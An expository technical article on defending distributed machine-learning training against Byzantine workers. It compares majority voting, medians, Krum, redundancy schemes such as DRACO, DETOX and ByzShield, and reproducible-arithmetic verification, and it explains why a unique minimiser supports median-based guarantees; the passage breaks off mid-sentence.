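# Majority voting over locally trained models under Byzantine attack, and why non-convex objectives limit it

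## Distributed training and malicious workers

Distributed training uses many computers, called workers, to fit one machine-learning model. Each worker computes on the data it holds, and one or more servers combine the workers' results. Engineers train models this way when the model or dataset is too large for one machine, or when the data's owners want it to stay where it is. For example, training Meta's language model Llama 3 405B took 16,384 graphics processors (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

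When training is spread across many machines, some will fail, and if strangers can join, some may lie. A majority vote is a common defence. Each of n workers trains a complete model on its own data and sends it to the server, which keeps the model that the majority sent. Whether this protects against f workers that send arbitrary models, where f is less than n/2, depends on the function that training minimises. If the function has a single minimum, honest workers end up with similar models and the vote can work. If it has several, as it generally does for neural networks, honest workers can end up with very different models, and the vote is no longer guaranteed to work.

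### What the workers compute

A model, for this purpose, is a list of d numbers, its parameter vector w. For large language models d runs to billions. A loss function ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on one example z. If worker i holds m examples, its own loss is the average over them:

$$F_i(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(w; z_{i,j})$$

The overall loss is the average over workers:

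$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(w)$$

Training searches for a w that makes F small. If some workers may be dishonest, F has to change, because their data may be made up. *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023) restricts the average in F to the n − f honest workers, but the server does not know which ones they are.

Even honest workers do not share exactly the same loss. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that all workers draw their examples from one common source. Each worker sees only a finite sample, so its loss F_i is a slightly different approximation to the loss over the whole source. The losses differ more if the workers also draw from different sources, as different people's phones do.

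The standard way to lower a loss is to follow its gradient, written ∇F(w), the vector that lists the slope of F along each of the d coordinates. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\, \nabla F(w_t)$$

Here γ is the step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) instead uses an estimate from one randomly chosen example or a small batch, which is correct on average but noisy. In each round of the distributed version that Pinot and Gupta describe, the server sends the current w_t to every worker, worker i returns its estimate g_i, and the server averages the n estimates and takes the step. Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance by n, which is much of the benefit of using more machines. The function the server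 uses to combine the n messages into one vector is called the *aggregation rule*, and in ordinary distributed training it is this plain average.

### The shape of the loss

With a single parameter x, the loss is a curve on a sheet of paper. The curve is *convex* if a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below it:

$$F(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda F(x) + (1-\lambda) F(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

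The parabola x² is the usual example of a convex function. A *minimiser* is a point where the loss is lowest. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that a convex function can only have no minimisers (eˣ keeps falling to the left without reaching a lowest value), exactly one, or infinitely many (a trough with a flat floor). It cannot have exactly two, because the curve between them cannot rise above the line joining them, so every point in between would also be a minimiser.

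*Strong* convexity asks for more: the curve must bend upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. For a constant μ > 0 and any two points w and w′,

$$F(w') \ge F(w) + \langle \nabla F(w), w' - w\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|w' - w\|^2$$

A strongly convex function always reaches a minimum, and does so at exactly one point. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that adding (μ/2)‖w‖² to any convex function makes it strongly convex, so a designer with a convex loss can ensure a unique minimiser by penalising large parameters. A small penalty does not guarantee this when the original loss is non-convex.

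All other functions are *non-convex*. One example is (x² − 1)², whose graph is shaped like a W with rounded corners. It has two valleys of equal depth, at −1 and 1, with a hump at 0. Adding 0.2x tilts the curve slightly and makes the left valley deeper. The bottom of the right valley is then only a *local minimum*, no higher than the points around it but higher than the bottom of the left valley. A point where the slope is zero, such as the bottom of either valley or the top of the hump, is a *stationary point*. The curve x³ has another kind of stationary point at 0, where it levels off and then continues in the same direction. With two or more parameters, the usual counterpart is a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the function rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass.

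Gradient descent follows only the local slope, so where it ends depends on where it starts. On the W-shaped curve, with small steps, a run from −2 settles at −1 and a run from 2 settles at 1. Both points have zero loss, but their average, 0, is at the top of the hump and has loss 1. This could not happen on a convex curve, where the midpoint of two points never has a higher loss than the worse of the two. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) observe in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* that convexity makes the average of good models a good model, but that this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

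### What a Byzantine worker may do

A machine that misbehaves arbitrarily is called Byzantine, after a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general must send an order to his lieutenants so that all the loyal ones obey the same order, even if some of the participants are traitors. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that a colleague talked him out of making the generals Albanian because Albanians might be offended.

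A *Byzantine worker* may send any message, while an *honest* worker follows the protocol on its own data. Researchers usually assume that Byzantine workers also know a great deal. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), they know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers have proposed, and they can plan together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat all f Byzantine workers as controlled by one adversary who is "omniscient but not omnipotent". This adversary sees the data, the algorithm and the traffic, but controls only its own workers. It cannot alter an honest worker's message. Because recipients can authenticate the sender, it also cannot forge such a message or mount a Sybil attack, in which one machine enrols under many names. Any voting scheme depends heavily on preventing Sybil attacks, since a machine enrolled under many names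 could cast a vote under each one.

Papers differ on whether the adversary can delay messages. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) assumes it cannot, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues allow delays as long as the adversary does not hold back all messages forever. Blanchard and colleagues use a simpler convention, in which rounds are synchronous and a worker that sends nothing counts as having sent the zero vector. They also assume that the server is reliable, but designs with several servers relax this assumption.

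The designer assumes an upper bound f on the number of malicious workers, and f must be below n/2. If half the workers could be malicious, the server might receive two equally large, internally consistent sets of messages and have no way to tell from them which set is honest. More generally, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that no aggregation rule can keep the ratio of its error to the spread among honest messages bounded unless n > 2f.

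Few real failures involve a coordinated, all-seeing adversary. Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware crashes, poisoned or irrelevant data, and machines hacked by outsiders. El Mhamdi, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, counts a worker with bad data as a bad worker, so a working computer with corrupted examples counts towards f. The case for assuming the worst is that a guarantee against such an adversary also holds against every milder fault, so nobody has to predict which fault will occur.

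Milder faults are common. The Llama 3 405B run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, by the count that Avraham and colleagues cite, most of them from faults in processors or memory. *Silent data corruption* is harder to notice than a crash, because a defective chip returns a wrong number without an error signal and training continues with it. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of pre-training to this cause, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Google's Gemini team estimated that such events could affect its training every one to two weeks, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *TrainSDC*. Xia and colleagues also flipped bits on purpose while training two small language models. Errors in the query and key values, which determine how strongly the model weighs one word against another, barely changed the loss at the time, so monitoring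 it for sudden jumps would have missed them, but they left the largest deviations at the end of the run.

Faulty chips do not coordinate their errors, though, so these figures support the need for some fault tolerance but provide little evidence about coordinated attacks. Open training runs come closer to the full threat model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with participants whom nobody had vetted in advance. The Agora run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The operator of such a run cannot inspect the hardware and has no employer's authority over the people who run it.

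### One liar controls the average

Against even one Byzantine worker, the plain average offers no protection. Let the honest workers send v₁, …, vₙ₋₁, and let the last worker want the average to equal some vector u of its own choosing. It needs to send a vector b that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(v_1 + \dots + v_{n-1} + b\right) = u$$

and the solution is

$$b = n u - (v_1 + \dots + v_{n-1})$$

Suppose four honest workers send the numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which sum to 4. A fifth, malicious worker can make the average −7 by sending 5 × (−7) − 4 = −39. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single malicious worker can likewise control the result of any weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero. The server could prevent this by giving the malicious worker zero weight, but it would first have to identify that worker.

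The algebra is the same whether the workers send finished models or gradients. If they send finished models, a malicious worker can choose the averaged model. If they send gradients, it can choose each update, so it can move the parameters from w_t to any target w* in one round by forcing the average to be (w_t − w*)/γ. A malicious worker that cannot see the other messages can't set the average exactly, but it can still push the average arbitrarily far off by sending a large enough vector.

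Enormous messages are easy to spot, and an obvious defense is to limit message size. Lidin and colleagues rescale each contribution relative to the median length so that no participant can dominate through size alone. If no message may be longer than c, replacing one honest message with a false one shifts the average of n messages by at most 2c/n. This limits the harm in a single round, but f malicious workers can still push in the same direction round after round. Yin and colleagues point out that a few Byzantine machines sending moderate, hard-to-detect values can still degrade learning significantly.

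A majority vote is attractive because the size of a malicious value doesn't affect its weight. If the four honest workers in the example had all sent exactly 1.0, they would outvote the malicious worker four to one, whether it sent −39 or 1.2. If more than f workers send the same value, at least one of them must be honest. Bareilles and colleagues remark that when n − f of the messages agree, any reasonable aggregation rule should return the value they share. Pinot and Gupta give a case where this happens in training. If all workers hold the same data and compute exact gradients, the honest messages are identical and the server needs only majority voting.

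Sampling noise makes honest workers send different messages, such as 0.9 and 1.1. With billions of coordinates, two workers that train on different examples will almost never send identical vectors. A vote therefore needs a looser definition of agreement. Several exist, but each works well only if the honest workers' vectors cluster closely.

### Combining once or at every step

How tightly the honest workers' results cluster depends on when the server combines them. In one design, each worker finishes training on its own data, producing a *local model*, and the server combines the local models once. In the other, the server combines the workers' gradients after every step and sends back the updated parameters before the next step.

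Combining at every step and combining only once are the two ends of a range. *Communication trade-offs for synchronized distributed SGD with large step size* (2019) describes both as settings of a single algorithm, in which workers take some number of local steps, average, and repeat. With 100 workers and a budget of a million gradients, combining at every step means 10,000 rounds of one step each, and combining once means one round of 10,000 steps. Covenant-72B uses 30 local steps per round. In conventional pre-training of large language models, workers combine at every step. All copies of the model hold identical weights, exchange gradients and apply the same update.

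The main argument for combining less often is that it reduces communication. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters takes tens of minutes over a home internet connection, while a whole training step in a datacentre takes less than a second. Among honest workers, combining less often need not reduce accuracy. Spiridonoff (2021), in *Communication-efficient SGD*, shows that averaging once can match the best possible rate of convergence in the long run, under assumptions that mainly concern how smooth the loss is near the optimum. The analysis also assumes that all workers are honest and have the same dataset.

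How often the server combines the workers' messages affects how well it can deal with malicious workers. If it combines them at every step, all honest workers compute their gradients at the same w_t, so those gradients differ only because the workers' examples differ, and later steps can correct a bad one. If it combines them only once, each honest worker sends the model it reached after a long separate run, and any difference in data, starting point or random sampling has had thousands of steps to grow. The server also has no later round in which to repair a mistake, which *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of communicating only once.

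Yin and colleagues analysed both designs, replacing the average with a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value among the workers separately for each parameter. Their guarantees for combining gradients at every step cover strongly convex, convex and smooth non-convex losses, but their guarantee for combining finished models covers only strongly convex quadratic losses.

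## What a majority vote over trained models can mean

Suppose five workers each train a one-parameter model. Three honest workers send 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, and two Byzantine workers send 5. A person would probably say the majority favours about 0.70, but a server needs an exact rule. People use "majority vote" for at least three such rules, which give different answers here.

### Exact matches, medians and close neighbours

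An *exact-match vote* returns the message that the most workers sent. In this example it returns 5, which has two votes, while each honest value has one. The rule is safe if f is below n/2 and all honest workers send the same message, because that message then gets at least n − f votes and any other gets at most f. If the honest messages differ even in the last digit, two colluding workers can win. The server could prevent this by accepting a model only if more than f workers send it. In this example it would need three matching messages, so it would accept no model.

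A *median* doesn't need identical messages. In order, the five values are 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 5 and 5, so the median is 0.71. When f is below n/2, more than f of the values lie at or above the median and more than f lie at or below it, so at least one value on each side is honest. The median of single numbers therefore always lies between two honest values, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. The Byzantine workers can still move the median slightly within the honest range, for example to 0.69 by sending −5 instead of 5.

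With many parameters, the coordinate-wise median keeps each parameter within the honest range for that parameter, but the resulting vector may be one that nobody sent. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The result can also be far from every honest model. If the honest values of each of the d parameters span at most r, the distance to an honest model can be as large as r√d, and for a billion parameters √d is about 32,000. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, treats each model as a whole, but it is also usually a vector that no worker trained.

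The remaining approach is to pick the submitted model with the closest neighbours. The obvious version picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat it. In the example, one of them sends 100 and the other sends 25.525, which is the average of all five messages. The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the messages, so the server picks 25.525.

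Their alternative, Krum, ignores distant messages. It scores each message by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the message with the lowest score. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, which is stricter than f < n/2. Five workers with f = 2 don't meet this condition. Each score then uses only one neighbour, and Krum selects a 5 because the distance between the two 5s is zero. If two more honest workers join with 0.68 and 0.72, each score uses three neighbours. The value 0.70 then scores 0.0006 and the value 5 scores about 37, so Krum selects an honest model.

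Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for gradients. If the honest gradients are not too noisy, the vector that Krum picks points, on average, roughly the same way as the true gradient. That means little for a finished model, but their way of comparing scores still gives a useful bound. Let D be the largest distance between any two honest models. Every honest model then scores at most (n − f − 2)D². A Byzantine model can win only if its score is no higher, and at least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours in its score are honest. So it must lie within

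$$D\sqrt{\frac{n-f-2}{n-2f-1}}$$

of some honest model. For seven workers and f = 2 this is about 1.22D. Krum may still return a malicious worker's model, but only one that resembles an honest model about as closely as the honest models resemble each other.

To tolerate every f below n/2, the server can instead examine all groups of n − f messages and keep the most compact one. In the original example that group is 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. Any group of this size contains at least one honest model, and the most compact group is no wider than the group of honest models, so every message in it lies within D of an honest model. Blanchard and colleagues reject this method because the computation it requires grows exponentially. With 100 workers and f = 49, the server would have to examine about 10²⁹ groups.

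All of these guarantees except the one for exact matching are relative to how far apart the honest models are. If D is large, a model within D of an honest one may be useless.

### When exact matching is sound

Exact matching works when all honest workers have the same data in the same order, the same starting parameters, the same random seed and the same program, and every operation in the program is deterministic. Every honest worker then produces the same model. If at most f of the 2f + 1 workers are Byzantine, at least f + 1 workers send that model, which is a majority.

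Honest workers that start from the same point and follow the same steps produce the same model, however many minima the loss has. On the W-shaped curve, if they all start from 2, they all finish in the same valley, even though the other is just as deep. Winning the vote shows that a model is the one the agreed program produces, but not that it is any good. If the shared data are poisoned, or the shared starting point leads to a poor local minimum, the honest workers will all produce the same bad model and it will win.

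The drawback is that 2f + 1 workers do the work of one. Blanchard and colleagues object that sending every worker the same data and making each repeat the whole calculation defeats the purpose of distributing it. Later systems try to avoid this by repeating only parts of the work.

### Repeating gradients instead of whole runs

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) repeats every gradient calculation on 2f + 1 workers and takes a vote after each step. With 15 workers, two of them Byzantine (f = 2), the server forms three groups of five and splits the batch of examples into three parts. All five workers in a group compute the gradient on the same part, so each does five times as much computing as it would without repetition. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the three winning gradients. Even if both Byzantine workers are in one group, the three honest workers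 there outvote them. The total is exactly what it would have been without an attack, so the final model is the same too. Any convergence proof for ordinary training therefore still applies, whether or not the loss is convex.

Chen and colleagues prove that no method can recover the exact total with less repetition. In a simple vote, if some part had only 2f copies, f false ones could force a tie, which is the same reason f must stay below n/2. Their paper also describes a version that needs the same amount of repetition but no separate groups. Each worker computes 2f + 1 consecutive parts around a circle and sends one weighted sum of them, and the server uses inconsistencies among the sums to identify which workers sent false ones.

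In the DRACO experiments, 45 workers trained small image and text classifiers while up to five of them, chosen at random at each step, sent false gradients. DRACO reached given accuracies roughly 2 to 19 times faster than training with a geometric median. In the tests with reversed gradients, DRACO reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and the geometric median never did. Much of DRACO's speed advantage comes from how slow the geometric median was, so the advantage would be smaller against a robust rule that took less time to compute. In one test on a larger image network, a step with the geometric median took 254 seconds, of which the server spent 212 computing the median. A step took 68 seconds with DRACO and 30 with plain averaging.

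Repetition also grows with f. At the largest f that a majority vote can tolerate, 2f + 1 equals n, so every worker computes everything and the objection of Blanchard and colleagues applies in full.

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) use smaller groups in *DETOX* and accept that some votes will go wrong. The server assigns workers to groups at random and takes a majority vote in each, counting a group with no majority as a zero vector. It then applies a robust rule, such as a coordinate-wise median, to the results. With 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, and groups of three, the attackers control a group only if at least two of them land in it. On average this happens in 0.43 of the 15 groups, so the attackers' share falls from 11% of the workers to about 3% of the votes. Larger groups reduce this share much faster, though the theorem that shows this requires fewer than one worker in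 40 to be Byzantine.

Rajput and colleagues tested this arrangement of 45 workers against the "a little is enough" attack, in which attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and send a vector shifted just far enough to do harm while still looking like noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43.7% with the coordinate-wise median alone and 86.21% with DETOX added. On the harder CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.64% to 59.51%. Voting may not account for all of the improvement, because each DETOX worker averaged 96 examples per step instead of 32. This makes honest gradients less noisy, so attackers can't shift their vector as far without standing out.

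Random groups protect against attackers who can't choose which workers they control, but *BYZSHIELD* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assumes that attackers can choose. If 15 workers form five groups of three, an attacker who knows the groups can corrupt two workers in the same group, win that group's vote, and so decide a fifth of the gradient.

ByzShield therefore spreads the repeats so that no two workers share much work. In its 15-worker version, the server divides each batch into 25 parts and arranges them on a five-by-five grid. It assigns the parts using three Latin squares, grids in which each of five symbols appears once in every row and column. Each symbol in each square corresponds to one worker, which computes the five parts under that symbol. Every part goes to three workers, and the squares are chosen so that any two workers have at most one part in common. Two corrupted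 workers can thus outvote the honest one on at most one part out of 25. The table gives the share of gradients that the worst choice of Byzantine workers can falsify.

| Byzantine workers out of 15 | ByzShield | Fixed groups of three (as in DRACO and DETOX) | No repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
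| 7 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

ByzShield does better than fixed groups in every row, but with six or seven attackers it does worse than no repetition. Each part has only three copies, so two attackers are enough to win a vote, and a large enough set of attackers can win many votes this way.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that in training runs on CIFAR-10, ByzShield had an average accuracy advantage of about 20% over earlier methods under the strongest attacks. A full run took 10.81 hours, compared with 4 hours for DETOX and 3.14 for the median alone, partly because each ByzShield worker sends several gradients per step instead of one.

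### Getting identical results from different machines

All these votes assume that honest workers with the same task return identical numbers, but their results often differ. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of pieces, and different chips split it differently.

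Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A *deterministic* program gives the same result each time on the same machine, while a *bitwise reproducible* program gives the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. The "deterministic mode" in common machine-learning software provides only determinism. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA states in its documentation for cuDNN, its widely used library of neural-network operations, that none of the library's routines guarantees bitwise reproducibility across chip architectures.

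An exact-match vote can fail when honest workers use different chips. Three honest workers on three different chips may send three slightly different models, in which case two Byzantine workers who send identical models win. The differences also don't stay small. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in a 4-bit number format on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same data and starting point. With the manufacturers' standard software, the losses on the two makes of chip differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the typical gap was around 1% and the largest was 20%.

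The server could count nearly equal messages as the same, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest clustering gradients if rounding causes problems. This is reasonable for a single step, where honest gradients differ very little. Over a long training run, a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest model may also accept a dishonest one.

The alternative is to remove the differences. For OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, including the sums across machines. They also made all chips handle extremely small numbers the same way, and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data stays the same regardless of how many machines take part. Anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record.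 The reproducible software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version.

A fixed order of addition isn't always enough, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently in low-precision formats. CertiSum avoids the rounding. In its 4-bit format, every number is a small whole number multiplied by a power of two. As long as a running total fits into 24 bits, the chip can store it exactly, and the order of addition no longer matters. On one of the two training datasets, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met this condition. The software checks for it during training and recomputes the exceptions exactly.

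With this method, the AMD and NVIDIA runs matched bit for bit through all 200 steps. On the larger inputs tested, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in the same 4-bit training without exact sums. That slowdown is far smaller than OPEN-1B's, although the baselines differ and 200 steps is a short run.

Large developers want repeatable training for their own reasons, such as finding bugs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that *DeepSeek-V4*'s training system is deterministic from end to end. Determinism alone doesn't make chips from different manufacturers produce the same results, which a vote among strangers with assorted hardware would need.

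Once results are reproducible, voting requires little communication. Workers can send a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the model changes, and the server needs the full model from only one of the workers whose hash won.

### Settling a dispute without a majority

Reproducibility can also remove the need for a majority. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that returns the right model if even one worker is honest. It relies on a referee that can't repeat the whole training run but can repeat a very small part of it.

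Suppose two workers run the same 10,000 training steps and report different models. Both send the referee hashes of their models at every 500th step. If the hashes agree at step 3,500 and differ at step 4,000, the workers rerun those 500 steps and send hashes at every 25th step. They then rerun the 25 steps in which the new hashes first differ and send a hash for each step. After repeating 525 steps, about 5% of the run, they have found the first step on which they disagree. Within that step, they compare hashes for each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, to find the first one with the same inputs but different outputs. The referee computes only that operation and rejects whichever worker got it wrong. With more than two workers, it repeats the procedure pair by pair.

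This is consistent with the rule that f must stay below n/2, which applies to a server that has only the workers' messages to rely on. Verde's referee can determine which answer to the disputed operation is correct, so the number of workers behind each answer is irrelevant. But if all the workers are dishonest, the referee will still accept a false model.

The system needs at least two full copies of the training run, and reproducible arithmetic makes each one slower. Arun and colleagues measured 67% extra time for training a 1-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU and 374% on a smaller GPU. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation need no second worker, but by their estimate they require at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. Verde's original software handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. OPEN-1B, from the same company, extended the approach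 to many GPUs.

*TAO* (2025) settles disputes without requiring bit-identical results. It narrows a disagreement down to one operation, allowing for normal rounding error along the way, then checks whether the disputed result lies within a mathematical limit on rounding error. Where that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether the error is larger than those seen in practice.

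Verde's referee needs the program, the starting parameters and the training data. DRACO, DETOX and ByzShield likewise need a server that can give the same examples to several workers. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out federated learning, in which people's data stay on their own devices. When each worker trains on data that only it holds, nobody else can repeat its calculation, and honest workers will send different models even if they make no errors. The server can then only take medians or look for models that are close to each other.

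## Why a unique minimiser makes the vote work

When honest workers train on different data, their models cluster more closely if their losses are similar and each loss curves sharply around its lowest point. On a sharply curved loss, a small change in the data moves the minimiser only slightly, so the honest models form a tight cluster and their median lies near that cluster.

### How curvature holds honest models together

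Suppose all workers draw their examples from one source. Let F now stand for the loss over the whole source, with minimiser w\*, and let ŵ_i be the minimiser of F_i, the loss on worker i's own m examples. If F_i is strongly convex with constant μ, the inequality that defines strong convexity holds both from w\* to ŵ_i and from ŵ_i back to w\*:

$$F_i(\hat w_i) \ge F_i(w^*) + \langle \nabla F_i(w^*), \hat w_i - w^*\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\hat w_i - w^*\|^2$$

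$$F_i(w^*) \ge F_i(\hat w_i) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\hat w_i - w^*\|^2$$

The lower line has no gradient term because the gradient of F_i is zero at its own minimiser. Adding the two lines cancels the losses. Since an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, what remains gives

$$\|\hat w_i - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla F_i(w^*)\|}{\mu}$$

The numerator measures the slope of the worker's loss at w\*, which comes from sampling error. The gradient over the whole source is zero at w\*, so ∇F_i(w\*) is an average of m independent errors that tend to cancel. If the gradient from one example typically has length V, the average over m examples typically has length V/√m, and an honest model typically lies within V/(μ√m) of w\*. With V = 1, μ = 0.5 and m = 10,000 examples per worker, that distance is 0.02.

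Now let the server take the coordinate-wise median, with f below n/2. Each entry stays within the honest range, so if every honest model is within r of w\*, every entry of the median is within r of the matching entry of w\*. Over d entries these errors could in principle add up to r√d, but an honest model at distance r can't be r away in many coordinates at once. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, bound the distance from the median to the honest average by

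$$\frac{n}{2(n-f)}\,\min\left(2\sqrt{n-f},\ \sqrt d\right)$$

times the largest distance between two honest models. For ten workers with one Byzantine, the factor is at most about 3.3, even for a model with a billion parameters.

This argument holds even if the Byzantine workers know everything and coordinate perfectly. However, its bound is never better than the accuracy of a single honest worker, so it shows no benefit from having many workers. Yin and colleagues report that earlier analyses of the median got about this far, and they prove a stronger result.

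### The one-round median

In their one-round algorithm, every worker minimises its own loss and sends the result, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median. Write α = f/n for the Byzantine fraction. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, that w may be any vector, and that the loss on every example is convex and quadratic:

$$\ell(w;z) = \tfrac12 w^\top H w + p^\top w + c$$

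Here the example z determines the matrix H, the vector p and the number c. Squared error in linear regression has this form. F and each honest worker's F_i must be strongly convex, so that every honest worker has exactly one minimiser. Without that assumption, a worker could follow the protocol and still send any of infinitely many models. In linear regression with inputs from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the assumption holds once a worker has at least as many examples as there are parameters.

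The theorem also limits the Byzantine fraction. For some ε > 0,

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(nmd)}{2n(1-\alpha)}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt m} \le \frac12 - \varepsilon$$

where C depends on the distribution of H and p and on the curvature of F. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 4/(nm), the median ŵ satisfies

$$\|\hat w - w^*\| \le \frac{C_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt m}\left(\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(nmd)}{2n(1-\alpha)}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

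The number σ measures how strongly a single example pulls on the minimiser. The factor C_ε is about 4 when ε = 1/6 and grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Without constants and logarithms, the error is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{m}$$

(Yin and colleagues use n for the examples per worker and m for the workers, the reverse of the letters here.)

Restricting the losses to quadratics makes the proof tractable. The minimiser of a quadratic has an explicit formula, −H̄⁻¹p̄, where the bars denote averages over the worker's examples. Averages of many independent quantities approximately follow a bell curve, which the proof relies on.

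### Where the error comes from

The term 1/√(nm) is ordinary sampling error, of the size the server would face if it held all nm examples itself.

The term α/√m is the damage the Byzantine workers can do. In each coordinate, the honest values form a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√m. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and all send enormous values. The median of the 100 messages is then the honest value with 50 of the 90 honest values below it, which is about 0.14 standard deviations too high. With 40 Byzantine workers the shift is about 0.97 standard deviations, and with 49 it is about 2.1. The harm is roughly proportional to the number of attackers when there are few of them, and it rises steeply as they approach half of the workers.

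No other rule would remove the α/√m term. Yin and colleagues prove that when the task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian source, every algorithm, however much it communicates, has a constant probability of an error of order α/√m + √(d/(nm)). To see where α/√m comes from, suppose the true mean is either 0 or a small number δ. The honest workers' averages then follow one of two bell curves whose centres are δ apart. If the curves overlap enough, the Byzantine workers can choose messages that fill in the difference, so that the full set of messages looks the same in both cases. For α = 0.1, they can do this up to δ = 0.28 standard deviations of the curves. The server's best answer is then δ/2, which is wrong by 0.14 standard deviations in either case, exactly as far as the same attackers can shift the median.

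The term 1/m comes from asymmetry in the local estimates. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, explain that a median of local estimates works because those estimates are spread almost symmetrically around the true value. With few examples per worker, the spread may be lopsided, so that its median differs from its mean. One distribution in their simulations has mean 0.33 and median 0.19. If each worker held a single example from it, the median across workers would approach 0.19 as more workers joined. As the number of examples per worker, m, grows, the distribution of local averages becomes more symmetric and the gap shrinks like 1/m. The gap is no larger than the ordinary sampling error once each worker has at least as many examples as there are workers.

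With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, the attackers' term and the sampling term are both 0.001 and the remaining term is 0.0001, while a single honest worker's error is of order 0.01. Raising the number of workers to 10,000, with a tenth still Byzantine, cuts the sampling term to 0.0001 but leaves the attackers' term at 0.001. Only more data per worker or a smaller share of attackers reduces the attackers' term.

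### A test outside the theorem's conditions

Yin and colleagues tested the one-round median on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided the 60,000 training images among ten workers, and each worker fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is convex but not quadratic. When all workers were honest, averaging the ten models gave 91.8% test accuracy. When one worker trained on random labels, the average fell to 83.7%, while the median reached 89.0%, recovering about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

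The attack was mild, because a worker with random labels doesn't use the other models or tailor its message to do damage. Ten workers would also be too few for the theorem even if the loss were quadratic. The classifier has about 7,850 parameters, so the square root in the condition on α is about 1.05, but the whole left side must stay below one half. With 6,000 examples per worker and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, the condition requires nearly 80 workers. The result is encouraging for convex losses in general, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

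Later work removes the restriction to quadratics. Wang, Zhu and Zhu (2023), in *Byzantine-robust distributed one-step estimation*, analyse the median of local minimisers for general convex losses, under conditions on smoothness and on curvature at w\*. With high probability, the error in each coordinate is at most of order

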